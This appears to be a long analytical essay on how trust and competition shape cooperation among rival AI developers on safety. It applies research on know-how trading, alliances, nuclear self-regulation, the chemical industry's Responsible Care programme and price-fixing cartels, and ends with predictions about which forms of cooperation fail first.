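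Aerospace engineers described behaviour to von Hippel and his students that fits the model. They said they normally shared most know-how freely with people at rival firms. When an important government contract was coming up, they stopped sharing anything that might affect who won it, then resumed after it was awarded. A competent engineer could have worked out most of this know-how independently, given time. There wasn't enough time before a contract competition, so being the only firm that had the know-how was briefly worth much more.

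The steel study is small, and von Hippel could not check the managers' accounts of their trading, although these were independent, detailed and very similar. The evidence from other industries is anecdotal and mixed. Trading seemed widespread among makers of waferboard, a product similar to plywood, but rare or absent among fabricators of powdered metals. Quanex said that secrecy was the norm among the speciality steel producers it regarded as its real competitors.

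Minimill engineers protected their firms' secrets by choosing what to reveal, one question at a time, and they trusted the rival mainly to reciprocate. Kale and colleagues had in mind a different kind of protection, in which a firm shows its partner everything and trusts it to ignore the valuable parts. Answering selected questions requires much less trust than letting a competitor's staff examine an unreleased AI model.

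### Would AI safety findings trade like steel know-how?

Von Hippel's rule predicts that AI developers will share a safety finding when keeping it to themselves would bring little advantage. A newly discovered jailbreak probably qualifies. A developer that warns its rivals can still fix its own model, and the rivals might well have found the weakness anyway. Secrecy could even harm the developer, since an accident at one company could hurt them all. Von Hippel mentions as an example that rivals in the chemical industry shared information about the hazards of dioxin, a toxic pollutant, but he did not study the case.

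A jailbreak is also easy to check. The minimill engineers could judge advice by trying it, so they could tell quickly whether a contact was worth keeping. A developer that receives a jailbreak can likewise run it on its own models the same day. A rival's assurance that its new model has no dangerous skills is much harder to check, because the developer would need access to the model and a lot of time. The rival could therefore give false assurances for months before anyone noticed.

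Discoveries about what a new model can do are more valuable to keep secret, especially just before a release. If developers behaved like the aerospace engineers, they would stop sharing information in the weeks before a major release, when a warning about a dangerous capability would be most useful. The aerospace firms could resume sharing once the government had awarded the contract, but developers that release new models every few months might have few such breaks in competition.

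Some safety techniques also make a product better. Suppose a developer finds a way to stop its AI agents from ignoring instructions during long tasks. The agents would be safer and customers would pay more for them, so the developer has a commercial reason to keep the method secret. The model includes only a finding's value to the firms. A technique that could prevent a serious accident at a rival may stay secret because most of the benefit would go to the public.

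Leaks also pose a different risk for AI developers than for minimills. Minimill managers knew they could not control what a trading partner passed on. Some avoided trading directly with rivals but accepted that those rivals might get their know-how anyway. The worst likely result was a stronger competitor, whereas a leaked jailbreak may reach someone who wants to use it in an attack. A developer therefore has to trust its partner to be discreet as well as to reciprocate.

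### Trust and performance across many alliances

Researchers have since combined many studies of trust between firms, though mostly to explain how well alliances perform rather than whether they keep secrets. *How Managers Can Build Trust in Strategic Alliances* (Meier, Lütkewitte and colleagues, 2016) pooled 64 studies covering 8,964 alliances and found a correlation of 0.54 between trust and performance, after adjusting for imprecise measurement (95 per cent confidence interval 0.48 to 0.60). Squaring the correlation shows that about 29 per cent of the variation in performance goes along with trust, which is a strong relationship by the usual standards of social science.

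Most of the studies measured performance by asking managers for their opinion, a weakness they share with Kale and colleagues' survey. The correlation between trust and performance was 0.55 for these subjective measures and 0.37 for the five objective ones. The difference was not statistically significant, but with so few objective measures the comparison could easily miss a real difference. A correlation of 0.37 means that trust and performance share only about 14 per cent of their variation. Meier and colleagues also warn that many studies relied on a single informant at a single time, and that most of what researchers know comes from successful alliances.

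Meier and colleagues also found that trust had a correlation of 0.63 with communication between the partners and 0.45 with the expectation of a continuing relationship. Its correlation with earlier cooperation was only 0.25, which fits Kale and colleagues' regressions, where previous alliances were a weak predictor. Meier and colleagues suggest that future studies should separate successful past relationships from unsuccessful ones, since earlier cooperation may have gone badly. Two AI developers that talk every week may thus be more likely to trust each other than two that have signed several agreements, although people also talk more to partners they already trust.

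A later meta-analysis of 60 studies, *Calculative trust, relational trust, and organizational performance*, bears on Williamson's objection that business trust is only calculation. Performance had a correlation of 0.46 with calculative trust, which rests on weighing gains and losses, and 0.49 with relational trust, which grows out of repeated dealings. The confidence intervals overlap widely, so neither correlation is clearly stronger. The meta-analysis also sorted the samples by the theory each study drew on, which is a rough guide to what the managers felt.

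The effect of trust may depend on whether a firm trusts its partner's skill or its honesty. *Competence- and Integrity-Based Trust in Interorganizational Relationships* (Connelly, Crook and colleagues, 2018) combined 150 samples covering 37,366 relationships to compare how far each kind of trust reduced the costs of dealing with a partner, such as monitoring it and settling disputes. Trust in honesty was about ten times as effective. Connelly and colleagues explain that people tend to see one poor piece of work as a lapse, but one dishonest act as a sign of bad character. By this reasoning, a developer could recover its partner's trust fairly easily after running a safety test badly, but might not after finding a danger and hiding it.

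The value of trust also depends on the conditions in which firms work. *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances*, a meta-analysis of more than 15,000 alliances, found that contracts work best when partners are fairly predictable but the business environment is not. Trust helps most when a firm is unsure what its partner will do but the environment is stable, and it becomes much less useful as the environment becomes less predictable. AI developers often can't see what their rivals are doing, which gives them a reason to rely on trust, but their technology and markets change so quickly that trust may help them less than it helped the average firm in these studies.

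## How does competition wear down trust between firms?

In the worked example, a firm that cheats gains 20 but loses future cooperation worth 36 today, so it is 16 better off keeping its promise. Competition can eliminate that margin. The table below shows the effect of changing each of three numbers alone, then all three together by smaller amounts.

| Change | Gain from cheating (*g*) | Yearly loss afterwards (*c* − *d*) | δ | Value today of the lost cooperation | Does the promise hold? |
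|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 4 | 0.9 | 36 | Yes |
| The gain from cheating doubles | 40 | 4 | 0.9 | 36 | No |
| The benefit of cooperating halves | 20 | 2 | 0.9 | 18 | No |
| A 10% chance each year that the race ends | 20 | 4 | 0.81 | 17 | No |
| Three smaller changes together | 24 | 3.2 | 0.864 | 20.3 | No |

In the last row, the gain from cheating rises by a fifth, the yearly loss falls by a fifth, and there is a 4 per cent chance each year that the race ends. The promise would hold under any two of these changes but not all three. A real partnership may likewise break down without any single event causing it.

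### Learning races

Partners in an alliance rarely have equal skills. Hamel (1991) points out in *Competition for competence and interpartner learning within international strategic alliances* that collaboration can therefore give one partner the chance to take over the other's skills and improve its own position. According to Kale and colleagues, Hamel's case studies showed that the firms that won this race to learn strongly intended to learn and created the right conditions for it. The winner, now a stronger competitor, can then leave the alliance or demand better terms from the partner that trained it.

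*The dynamics of learning alliances* (Khanna, Gulati and Nohria, 1998) explains the race by distinguishing common benefits, which go to all the partners in an alliance, from private benefits, which a single firm gains by applying what it has learned from its partner to business outside the alliance. If two AI developers test each other's models for skill at cyberattacks, the common benefit is a lower risk of a serious accident. One developer would gain a private benefit if it worked out how its rival trained its model to write good code, then used the method in a competing product.

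Khanna and colleagues argue that competition within an alliance is most severe when private benefits are large relative to common ones. That ratio is higher for a firm with a lot of business outside the alliance, because it has more places to use what it learns. Safety work is a small part of what AI developers do, and they compete in most of the rest. Access to a rival's unreleased model would therefore bring a developer large private benefits, whereas details of a jailbreak have few uses beyond fixing the weakness.

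Private benefits can give a firm a reason to hold back even when it expects its partner to cooperate. *The Role of Incentives and Communication in Strategic Alliances* (Agarwal, Croson and Mahoney, 2010) gives an example in which each firm earns 170 if both cooperate and 110 if neither does. If only one cooperates, it earns 100 and the other earns 120. Game theorists call this an assurance game, because each firm wants to cooperate as long as it expects the other to do the same. But if the firm that held back could also gain secrets worth 70, it would earn 190. Each firm would then earn more by holding back whatever its partner did, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma.

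In a laboratory experiment, Agarwal and colleagues randomly paired participants and varied their payoffs and their opportunity to communicate. They concluded that well-aligned incentives are necessary for an alliance to succeed, but not sufficient. Communication brought additional benefits, although economic theory often discounts such talk. Regular meetings between AI developers may therefore help them cooperate where they already share an interest, but will do little where a developer has much to gain by not cooperating.

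*A note on the dynamics of learning alliances* (2000) objects that Khanna and colleagues' account of alliances relies on simple economic models, which leaves it somewhat disconnected from how firms manage alliances. Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2020), in *Knowledge sharing in alliances and alliance portfolios*, note that many firms form alliances to learn but few seem to be racing. They also repeat an older objection that a firm expecting to lose the race would have no reason to enter it.

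One example is Nypro, a plastics company that worked with Vistakon, a division of Johnson & Johnson, on moulds for disposable contact lenses. Nypro's senior managers opposed closer integration of the two engineering teams. They worried that Vistakon's engineers would learn Nypro's trade secrets and then take jobs with its competitors, or that Vistakon would develop another way to make lenses. They also worried that even if the project succeeded, Vistakon might use its knowledge of Nypro's process to push down prices.

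Invented numbers can illustrate the argument Arora and colleagues build on such cases. Suppose a joint project is worth 20, and sharing know-how costs each firm 4. Once they have shared it, the faster learner could walk away and earn 12 alone, leaving the slower one with a loss of 2. Staying together therefore earns the firms 10 more in total than separating. If they split that 10 evenly, the faster learner gets 17 (12 + 5) and the slower one gets 3 (−2 + 5). The slower learner would pay 4 to receive 3, so it refuses to share and the project never happens.

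The faster learner can do better by limiting what it can learn from its partner. If walking away would earn it only 4 and do its partner no harm, the same rule gives it 12 and its partner 8, so both are better off. Arora and colleagues report that Intel, Toyota and Cisco appear to have done something similar by putting walls between teams. An AI developer could likewise bar the people who test a rival's model from working on the developer's own products.

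If Arora and colleagues are right, learning races do harm mainly because firms that fear them cooperate less. Theft would be rare, and more often a partner would share less than it could.

Having several partners can also help. If two partners know much the same things, a firm gains little more by taking know-how from both than by taking it from one. Arora and colleagues show that sharing can then work across a group even when it would fail in a single alliance. The leading AI developers probably know many of the same things, so sharing among five of them might be more stable than sharing between two.

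### Needing the partner less

Firms can also lose interest in each other when neither has tried to gain an advantage over the other. In 1998 Jeffrey Dyer and Harbir Singh, one of Kale's co-authors, proposed the relational view, which explains some of a firm's profits by its relationships with other firms. Two firms can earn more together than either could alone if their resources complement each other, they share knowledge, they make investments tailored to the partnership, and they govern it well, for example through informal trust.

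*The Relational View Revisited* (Dyer, Singh and Hesterly, 2018) considers how the benefits of an alliance change as it ages. Complementary resources give firms a reason to start an alliance, but their value can fade. How quickly an alliance becomes valuable and how quickly it is likely to dissolve depend on how interdependent the partners' resources are. Dyer and colleagues also argue that the informal trust and repeated ties that create value early on may lower performance later.

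A developer with a small security team may rely on a rival's warnings about new attacks. If it hires more people over two years and they come to find most of the attacks themselves, the rival's warnings are worth half as much to it, even though they are as good as before. In the worked example, *c* − *d* falls from 4 to 2, and the cooperation the developer would lose by cheating is worth only 18. It now gains more from cheating than it loses, even though it has no complaint against its partner and may still like the people there.

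The condition has to hold for each firm separately. Suppose one firm's yearly benefit falls to 2 while the other's rises to 6, so the total stays the same. The firm that gets 2 will cheat. Its partner could prevent this by giving up 1 a year, for example by passing on more warnings than it receives. The first firm would then have 27 at stake and would keep its promise. Insisting on strictly equal exchange can therefore end a relationship that both firms would have done better to continue.

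### A bigger prize and a nearer end

The promise fails when the gain from cheating grows faster than the value of cooperation. Market growth doesn't by itself make cheating more attractive. If every amount in the example doubled, a firm could gain 40 by cheating but would lose cooperation worth 72. The gain from cheating would grow faster if a lead of a few months became much harder for rivals to make up. A developer that secretly broke a joint slowdown would then gain far more than before, while the slowdown might be worth no more to it.

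Future cooperation is also worth less to firms if they expect the race between AI developers to end sooner. It could end because one firm pulled so far ahead that the others no longer mattered to it, or because a government took control of the technology. If the firms see a 10 per cent chance each year that the race will end, δ falls from 0.9 to 0.81 and the value of future cooperation drops from 36 to about 17.

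Cooperation can break down before the danger arrives. If both firms are sure that the yearly risk will reach 10 per cent in 2029 and stay there, each expects the other to cheat in 2029. Each then has reason to cheat the year before, and so on back to the present, just as with a known end date. Developers disagree about when the race might end, which could keep them cooperating for longer. Believing that the end is near would do as much damage even if the belief were mistaken.

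A case from New York's garment industry suggests that real firms do not always behave this way. For *The Sources and Consequences of Embeddedness for the Economic Performance of Organizations* (1996), the sociologist Brian Uzzi spent 117 hours interviewing 43 people at 23 clothing firms. The interviewees distinguished "arm's-length" dealings, which were mostly about price, from "close" relationships, in which firms trusted each other, shared detailed information and solved problems together.

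Uzzi describes a manufacturer that had decided to move all its production to Asia. It told its close contractors nine months in advance so that they could look for other work, but didn't tell the contractors it dealt with at arm's length. The warning was risky because a contractor that knew it was losing the account had less reason to do careful work. One of the close contractors told Uzzi separately that he had kept up his quality in return. Uzzi concludes that firms with close ties go on cooperating even when both know the relationship is ending.

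This is a single case, although both sides confirmed it. The manufacturer was also these contractors' customer, not their competitor, so warning them meant giving up some security but did not give them a lead in its own market. An AI developer that kept to a slowdown in what it believed were the last months of the race would give up far more.

### When the people leave

Resignations erode relational capital faster than they deplete either firm's original staff, because a personal tie requires both people to stay. If a fifth of the relevant staff leave each firm every year, about half of each original group remains after three years, but only about a quarter of the original pairs are intact.

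Competition can speed up staff turnover, since rivals have good reason to hire each other's best people. It also makes each departure more worrying, as Nypro's fears about Vistakon's engineers show. Successors face the same payoffs as the people they replaced, but they have no experience of the partner's behaviour and so have less reason to expect cooperation.

An introduction can repair some of the damage. Most of the close ties in Uzzi's study began with an earlier personal relationship or with a go-between whom both sides trusted. In one case, a man named Norman asked a chief executive to help Diana, a manufacturer whose company was in trouble. The chief executive hardly knew her, but he cut her fabric for 40 cents a garment, though the work was worth 80. She offered no contract, collateral or promise of future business. Her company recovered, and the two firms developed a close tie.

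A security engineer leaving an AI developer could do what Norman did and introduce a successor to the people she trusts at other firms. This would work only if she left on good terms and had time to make the introductions. A sudden move to a competitor might end the tie and make her former contacts suspicious.

Reputation was a weaker substitute than Uzzi had expected. One interviewee said that manufacturers could "play hit-and-run for years" before their reputation caught up with them. The industry had hundreds of firms with high turnover, and people heard contradictory things about them. Reputation should work better among a handful of AI developers that journalists watch closely, at least for conduct that outsiders can see.

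### Too much trust

Trust can also weaken a relationship by giving a partner the chance to cheat undetected. A chief executive told Uzzi about sending a contractor fabric for 500 garments and getting 480 back. The contractor could blame the trucker or say that the original shipment was short. A contractor that kept 20 garments from every customer would have "a nice little business on the side". The executive took this as proof of how much trust matters, but it also shows how a trusted partner could steal. Similarly, an AI developer that receives fewer warnings than usual from a rival can't tell whether the rival found fewer attacks or withheld some.

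Firms tend to check less on partners they trust more, which can make cheating worthwhile. Suppose that cheating in the worked example brings a firm only 12 a year. If its partner would notice within two years, the firm does better to keep its promise. But if the partner checks so rarely that cheating would stay hidden for three years, the gains are worth about 32.5 today and the lost cooperation about 29, so the firm cheats.

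Research on buyers and suppliers supports this concern. In *The dark side of buyer–supplier relationships* (2011), Villena, Revilla and Choi combined survey answers with objective measures of performance, which avoids some of the problems of relying on managers' opinions. They found that a buyer's performance suffered from either too little or too much social capital (an inverted U). With too much, buyers made less objective decisions and suppliers became more opportunistic. A follow-up by Villena, Choi and Revilla, *Mitigating Mechanisms for the Dark Side of Collaborative Buyer–Supplier Relationships* (2021), adds inertia and overlapping knowledge to these problems.

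Uzzi looked for a similar pattern in the survival of 479 New York contractors, using records from the garment workers' union. About a quarter of the city's contractors in this trade failed in 1991. The records did not measure trust, so he used how concentrated a contractor's work was among its customers, which his interviewees considered a sign of close ties. His index was the sum of the squares of each customer's share of the work, so a contractor with a single customer scored 1. The predicted failure rate was 27 per cent for contractors with the most scattered work and 14 per cent for those with the most concentrated.

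Contractors with close ties were less likely to fail, but having partners with close ties helped only up to a point. Uzzi's second index measured how much a contractor's customers concentrated their orders on a few contractors. He estimated that the risk of failure was lowest at about 0.26 on this index, roughly the value if each customer divided its orders equally among four contractors. Compared with that point, the odds of failure were about twice as high where customers spread their orders most thinly and about three times as high where they concentrated them most.

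The evidence for this U-shaped curve is modest, because the result was significant only in a one-sided test. The data also cover less than two years, so Uzzi can't rule out that healthy firms attract close ties instead of benefiting from them. He explains the curve by arguing that firms in a closed circle stop hearing from outsiders. He cites research that found closed networks contributed to the decline of steelmaking in the Ruhr and watchmaking in Switzerland. In *Social Structure and Competition in Interfirm Networks* (1997), he adds that such firms become more vulnerable to outside shocks.

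If safety teams at AI developers compare notes mainly with each other, they could come to share assumptions about which dangers matter and overlook one that an outsider would have spotted. Close ties can also turn hostile. One of Uzzi's interviewees said that a close partner who felt cheated would stay in business "just long enough to get even", which an arm's-length partner would be unlikely to do.

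### Do alliances between rivals fail sooner?

The most direct evidence comes from *When Competition Eclipses Cooperation* (Park and Russo, 1996), a study of joint ventures in the electronics industry. Park and Russo used event history analysis, which estimates how a venture's features affect its chance of ending at each age, if it has lasted that long. Ventures whose partners competed with each other outside the venture were significantly less likely to survive. Park and Russo analysed buyouts by one partner separately, so a friendly buyout did not count as a failure.

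The ventures' risk of failure also changed with age, rising to a peak in the middle term and then declining. Partners may start with enough goodwill or committed money to get through the early period. The later decline could mean that surviving partners grew to trust each other, or just that the weakest ventures had already failed. The information-sharing agreement between members of the Frontier Model Forum was less than two years old in December 2026. If it follows the same pattern, its survival to that point is weak evidence that it will last.

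Partners in a joint venture usually have more money invested in it than AI developers have in their safety agreements. This makes the finding more worrying for the developers, because competition damaged partnerships even when the partners had money at stake. But a joint venture has to pay for itself, whereas exchanging warnings costs so little that firms might continue it out of habit.

Similar backgrounds do not seem to protect partnerships much. Park and Ungson (1997), in *The effect of national culture, organizational complementarity, and economic motivation*, used the same method to study 186 joint ventures. They found that cultural distance between the partners had no general effect on whether a venture dissolved, and that ventures between American and Japanese firms lasted longer than those between two American firms. A common nationality may therefore not keep the leading American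 developers together.

Other research appears to point the other way. *When does trust matter to alliance performance?* (Krishnan, Martin and Noorderhaven, 2006) covers 126 alliances between Indian firms and foreign partners. Trust was more strongly linked to performance when firms had more difficulty anticipating and understanding what their partners would do (behavioural uncertainty). The link was weaker when uncertainty from outside the alliance, such as a change in technology, was high (environmental uncertainty). Rivals have more reason than other partners to hide their plans, so the first result suggests that trust matters more when partners compete.

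The two findings conflict less than they seem to. Park and Russo compared how long ventures lasted with and without competition, while Krishnan and colleagues compared how much trust helped under different conditions. Suppose 70 in 100 alliances between non-competing firms succeed when trust is low and 80 when it is high, while among rivals the figures are 30 and 60. Rivals then do worse at either level of trust, but high trust adds 30 successes per 100 alliances for them and only 10 for non-competing firms.

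Neither study establishes whether rivals can build that trust and keep it. Competition may make trust both more useful and harder to sustain. Rivals that never trusted each other enough to form an alliance, or that ended one within months, also tend to be missing from the data.

The result on unstable environments is less encouraging for AI developers. SFU Business' *When Does Trust Matter to Alliance Performance?* (2006) quotes Rekha Krishnan as saying that firms "become complacent when they trust too much". When trouble comes from outside the alliance, trusting partners tend to accept each other's information without checking it, and they avoid changes that might upset the relationship. Two developers could therefore reassure each other that a testing method still works after a new kind of model has made it obsolete.

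When both kinds of uncertainty are high, as they probably are for AI developers, contracts do not make up for weak trust. Krishnan's later meta-analysis, *The effectiveness of contractual and trust-based governance in strategic alliances*, found that detailed contracts hurt performance in those conditions, and it suggests that firms might do better to bring the activity under one owner. For AI developers, the closest option short of a merger might be a jointly owned body that tests everyone's models.

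All of these studies treat competition as a fact about the market. *Competition and Cooperation*, a review of research on when competitors cooperate, argues that perception and social identity matter more than industry structure. If so, two developers whose staff saw each other as colleagues working on a common problem might cooperate for longer than their payoffs would suggest. Payoffs would still limit that cooperation, since executives and investors may see the rivalry differently from the staff.

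### Six predictions for AI developers

The following predictions are inferences from the model and from evidence about other industries.

1. A joint slowdown should fail first, because a developer gains the most by cheating on it. Common standards should fail next, followed by the testing of each other's models. Exchanges of jailbreaks and attack warnings should last longest, although developers should stop sharing news of their own models' dangerous capabilities much earlier. A slowdown that outlasted the exchange of warnings would be strong evidence against this reasoning.

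2. Cooperation should weaken before it ends. Developers would send warnings later, give testers less access and interpret standards more loosely, and open betrayal should be rare. This should happen temporarily before major releases. It should become permanent if developers come to believe that one of them is about to take a decisive lead, even if they are wrong.

3. Agreements should be at greater risk a few years after they begin than in their first year or two. This is the least certain prediction, because it carries over a pattern from joint ventures in electronics to much looser arrangements.

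4. Cooperation should fail soonest between developers that sell similar products to the same customers. Within a pair, the developer with the stronger safety and security teams should lose interest first, because it has less to learn from the other. The weaker one could delay this by contributing more than it receives.

5. A tie that depends on two or three people should weaken soon after they leave, even if both companies remain officially committed to it. Ties that connect researchers, security engineers and executives should survive more departures, especially if the people leaving introduce their successors.

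6. Regular checks should prolong cooperation more than warm relations alone. Keeping testers apart from product teams should help too, and so should exchanging information among several developers instead of in pairs. If two developers trust each other so much that they stop checking, their cooperation should appear healthy for longer, but cheating could go on for years before either noticed.

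## How long has cooperation between rivals lasted in other industries?

American nuclear operators have inspected each other's plants since shortly after the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. In 1989, American chemical companies promised to run cleaner and safer plants under a programme called Responsible Care. Firms in many other industries have formed cartels to keep prices high. These last about five years on average, though some collapse within months and others survive for decades.

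In all these cases, firms relied on each other to keep promises that were hard to enforce in court. None of the cases closely matches AI development, but the differences among them help explain why some cooperation lasts.

| | Nuclear operators | Responsible Care | Price-fixing cartels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who cooperated | 26 utilities with 104 reactors | About 180 chemical companies | Usually a few firms that dominate a market |
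| What cheating paid | Savings on maintenance and training | Savings on pollution control | Customers taken from other members |
| How others could detect it | Inspections every two years | Companies graded themselves | Members exchanged sales figures |
| What punished it | Peer criticism, backed by a regulator and an insurer | Embarrassment; the association could expel members but never did | Forced purchases from other members, and sometimes price wars |
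| How long cooperation lasted | Since 1979 | Since 1989, but members did not improve faster than other firms | About five to eight years on average |

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

The partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, in Pennsylvania, hurt the whole nuclear industry, including operators that had never had a serious accident. The NRC, the government commission that regulates American reactors, reports that insurance pools paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The public's reaction also kept the industry from expanding in the United States for more than three decades, according to the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, which studied other dangerous industries after the 2010 oil spill.

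Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), describes how the operators responded by regulating themselves. They set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which focuses on sharing safety knowledge and on peer criticism (Claims Journal, 2010). The government had mostly let the utilities decide how to manage their plants, and the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* credits the institute with largely filling that gap. By the time of the oil spill commission's report, the institute was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*.

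A utility that skimped on maintenance saved money but could do little with the savings to take customers from other utilities. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) notes, citing Rees, that government regulation reduced competition between the operators. An operator therefore lost almost nothing by teaching another how to stop a pump from failing. In terms of von Hippel's model of know-how trading, the extra value of being the only firm that knows something (*e*) was close to zero.

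Powerful outsiders also backed the institute. Twice, it chose to show the NRC its assessment of a plant. The NRC could then make its own inspection, and in one of these cases it ordered a shutdown. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". Operators also depend on Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, the only company that provides the property insurance the NRC requires, which is at least $1.06 billion at each reactor site.

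Rees concluded that the institute had greatly reduced the risk of accidents. World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture* reports that the institute's chief executive and a former chairman told the oil spill commission much the same, but they were hardly neutral. The institute's effect is hard to isolate because it covered the whole industry and the NRC was tightening its rules at the same time. Some dangers also escaped notice. In 2002, shortly after the NRC had rated the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio in its top category, workers there found that leaking acid had eaten deep into the reactor's steel lid.

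### Chemical companies and Responsible Care

In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole chemical industry. Between 1980 and 1990, the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent. In industry polls, only people who lived within a few miles of a plant distinguished between chemical companies.

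The chemical industry's main trade association launched Responsible Care in October 1989 and required all its members to take part. The programme had more than 100 management practices, but King and Lenox point out that it set no targets for results. One code called for continuing reductions in waste without specifying how large they should be, so a company could comply by using less paper in its offices.

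Each company graded its own progress once a year and sent in a report signed by its chief executive, which no outsider had to check. The association's policy was to expel companies that persistently ignored the programme, but it had never done so, and a board member described its approach as "velvet glove, but no iron fist". A company could therefore do very little and still point to its membership if it had an accident.

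King and Lenox tested whether members cleaned up faster than other companies. They used the toxic release reports that factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms. The data run from 1987, before the programme began, to 1996.

They weighted each chemical by the size of spill that requires emergency action, so one pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They estimated what a facility of a given size would normally emit in its branch of the industry, and scored each facility by how far it was above or below that level. This kept a firm from looking clean just because it was small or made a product that caused little pollution.

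On this measure, members improved more slowly than non-members. The difference was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox used fixed effects, but that method relies here on the few firms that joined or left during the period, so it could easily have missed a real difference. King and Lenox found no sign that membership helped, but their results leave open whether it did any harm.

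The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the decade. Non-members improved faster after 1990, while members continued at about their earlier pace. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn critics' attention to the companies outside it. Lenox later attributed the industry's progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

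Members also polluted more than non-members of similar size in the same branch of the industry. Some may have joined to shield themselves from criticism. But large and well-known companies were also more likely to join, and they had the most to lose from the industry's bad reputation. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully, which would make their emissions appear higher. The study did not measure accidents, so it can't show whether the programme prevented any.

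King and Lenox attribute the disappointing result partly to what the companies were trying to protect. Fishermen who take too many fish run out of fish, whatever the public thinks. Pollution hurt the chemical companies mainly by damaging their shared reputation, which a trade association can try to improve without reducing pollution.

The number of participating firms in the study grew from 130 in 1990 to 160 in 1996, so Responsible Care would have looked successful if judged by its survival. This fits the prediction that cooperation weakens more often through loose interpretation than through open betrayal. An agreement between AI developers could likewise keep all its signers for years and have little effect on how they test their models.

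By 2002 the association had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme with third-party verification, the Duke Chronicle reports. In *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, from the Tuck School of Business, King says his research with Lenox helped the programme "achieve its promise". He also argues that effective programmes tend to combine outside pressure with impartial checks and a forum for revising the rules. But plants did not necessarily become cleaner under the stricter rules, and King and Lenox's data end too early to show whether outside checks made a difference.

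### Price-fixing cartels

Price-fixing harms customers and is illegal in the United States and the European Union, but it is also the clearest example of rivals cooperating without enforceable contracts. Cartel members compete for the same customers, and a member that loses sales because another breaks the agreement can't sue.

Suppose that *n* identical firms share a profit of 100 a year by keeping prices high. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes the whole 100 for one year, after which competition reduces everyone's profit to zero. If the firm keeps the agreement, it gets 100/*n* every year, which is worth (100/*n*)/(1 − δ) today. It does better to keep the agreement if

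δ ≥ 1 − 1/*n*.

Two firms therefore need a δ of at least 0.5, five firms need 0.8 and ten need 0.9. Cooperation is harder to sustain in a larger group because each firm gets a smaller share of the benefit but can gain just as much by cheating.

Cartels vary widely in how long they last. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, compared earlier studies and found average durations between 3.7 and 10 years. The 10-year average comes from legal Japanese export cartels, which had their government's support. In the studies that reported the share of cartels lasting at least ten years, it ranged from 12 to 37 per cent. A cartel in aluminium phosphide, a pesticide, lasted from January to November 1990, and the De Beers diamond cartel lasted a century before it first broke down.

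Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, studied 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. The sample probably misses many cartels that failed within weeks, since these leave few records, which would make the average too high. But prosecutors also ended many cartels that might otherwise have continued.

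Evidence on whether cartels become less likely to collapse as they age is mixed. In the later study, the proportion of cartels still operating fell steeply over the first several years and then levelled off. But the earlier study cites research on American export cartels which found that a cartel in its tenth year was at least 28 per cent more likely to dissolve than one in its fifth. Neither result clearly supports the prediction that agreements between AI developers will be at greatest risk after a few years.

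### Why cartels end

Cheating ends cartels less often than the simple model suggests. Of the 81 international cartels, almost 80 per cent ended when the authorities intervened, and only six ended mainly because of cheating. In the earlier study's 19 industry case studies, new competitors broke up just over a third of the cartels, disputes over terms ended about a quarter, and cheating ended fewer than a tenth.

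Older statistical studies do not necessarily contradict this. They attribute between 24 and 59 per cent of breakdowns to internal conflict, but they count cheating and disagreement together. Two firms can fall out over market shares even if both have kept every promise.

Some of the cartel breakups attributed to antitrust action also had economic causes. Authorities offer lenient treatment to a firm that confesses, and a firm is more willing to confess when its cartel is no longer profitable. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc belonged to cartels in methionine, an animal feed additive, and methylglucamine, a chemical used in medical imaging. It reported the methionine cartel, which had lost most of its effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join, but did not mention the methylglucamine cartel, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

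Outsiders can destroy a cartel even when all its members keep to their agreement. Chinese producers of vitamin B6 increased their share of the world market from 3 per cent in 1991 to 48 per cent in 1993, and the members of the vitamin B6 cartel abandoned it the following year. High prices add to this risk by giving other companies a reason to enter the market.

Rapid growth can also make collusion harder. Levenstein and Suslow cite evidence from Britain that firms are most likely to collude in markets with moderate growth. Growth makes future cooperation more valuable, but very rapid growth attracts new competitors and makes the future harder to predict. In the study of international cartels, firms close to bankruptcy were too impatient to maintain an agreement, which corresponds to a low δ in the model. Changes in general interest rates had little effect.

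### How cartels hold together

Unlike in the worked example, one act of cheating rarely ends cooperation in a cartel for good. Cartels put more effort into preventing cheating than into punishing it, and when it happens they often ignore it, match it or negotiate a remedy.

About 80 per cent of the international cartels exchanged figures on sales, production or prices. Some used an intermediary. European cartonboard makers, for instance, sent regular reports to Fides, a Zurich company that combined them and sent back totals. A third of the cartels also had rules for compensation. If a member of the vitamin A cartel sold substantially more than its quota in a year, it had to buy vitamins from the others to make up their shortfall. This removed much of the gain from cheating, and nobody had to prove that the firm had cheated rather than just had a good year.

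Levenstein and Suslow found that cartels with compensation rules were significantly less likely to break up. Only 19 per cent of the cartels carried out punishments, and these were more likely to collapse. The punishments may not have caused the collapses, since a cartel with serious problems has more occasion to punish. The threat of retaliation may still be necessary, because almost every cartel in the study had one.

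Cartels also adjust their rules as they learn. American sugar refiners met every week to settle questions their original agreement left open, and added new restrictions when members found new ways to cheat. Swedish brewers negotiated for a decade with little success before they formed a working cartel in 1894. They formed another in 1906 that lasted fifty years.

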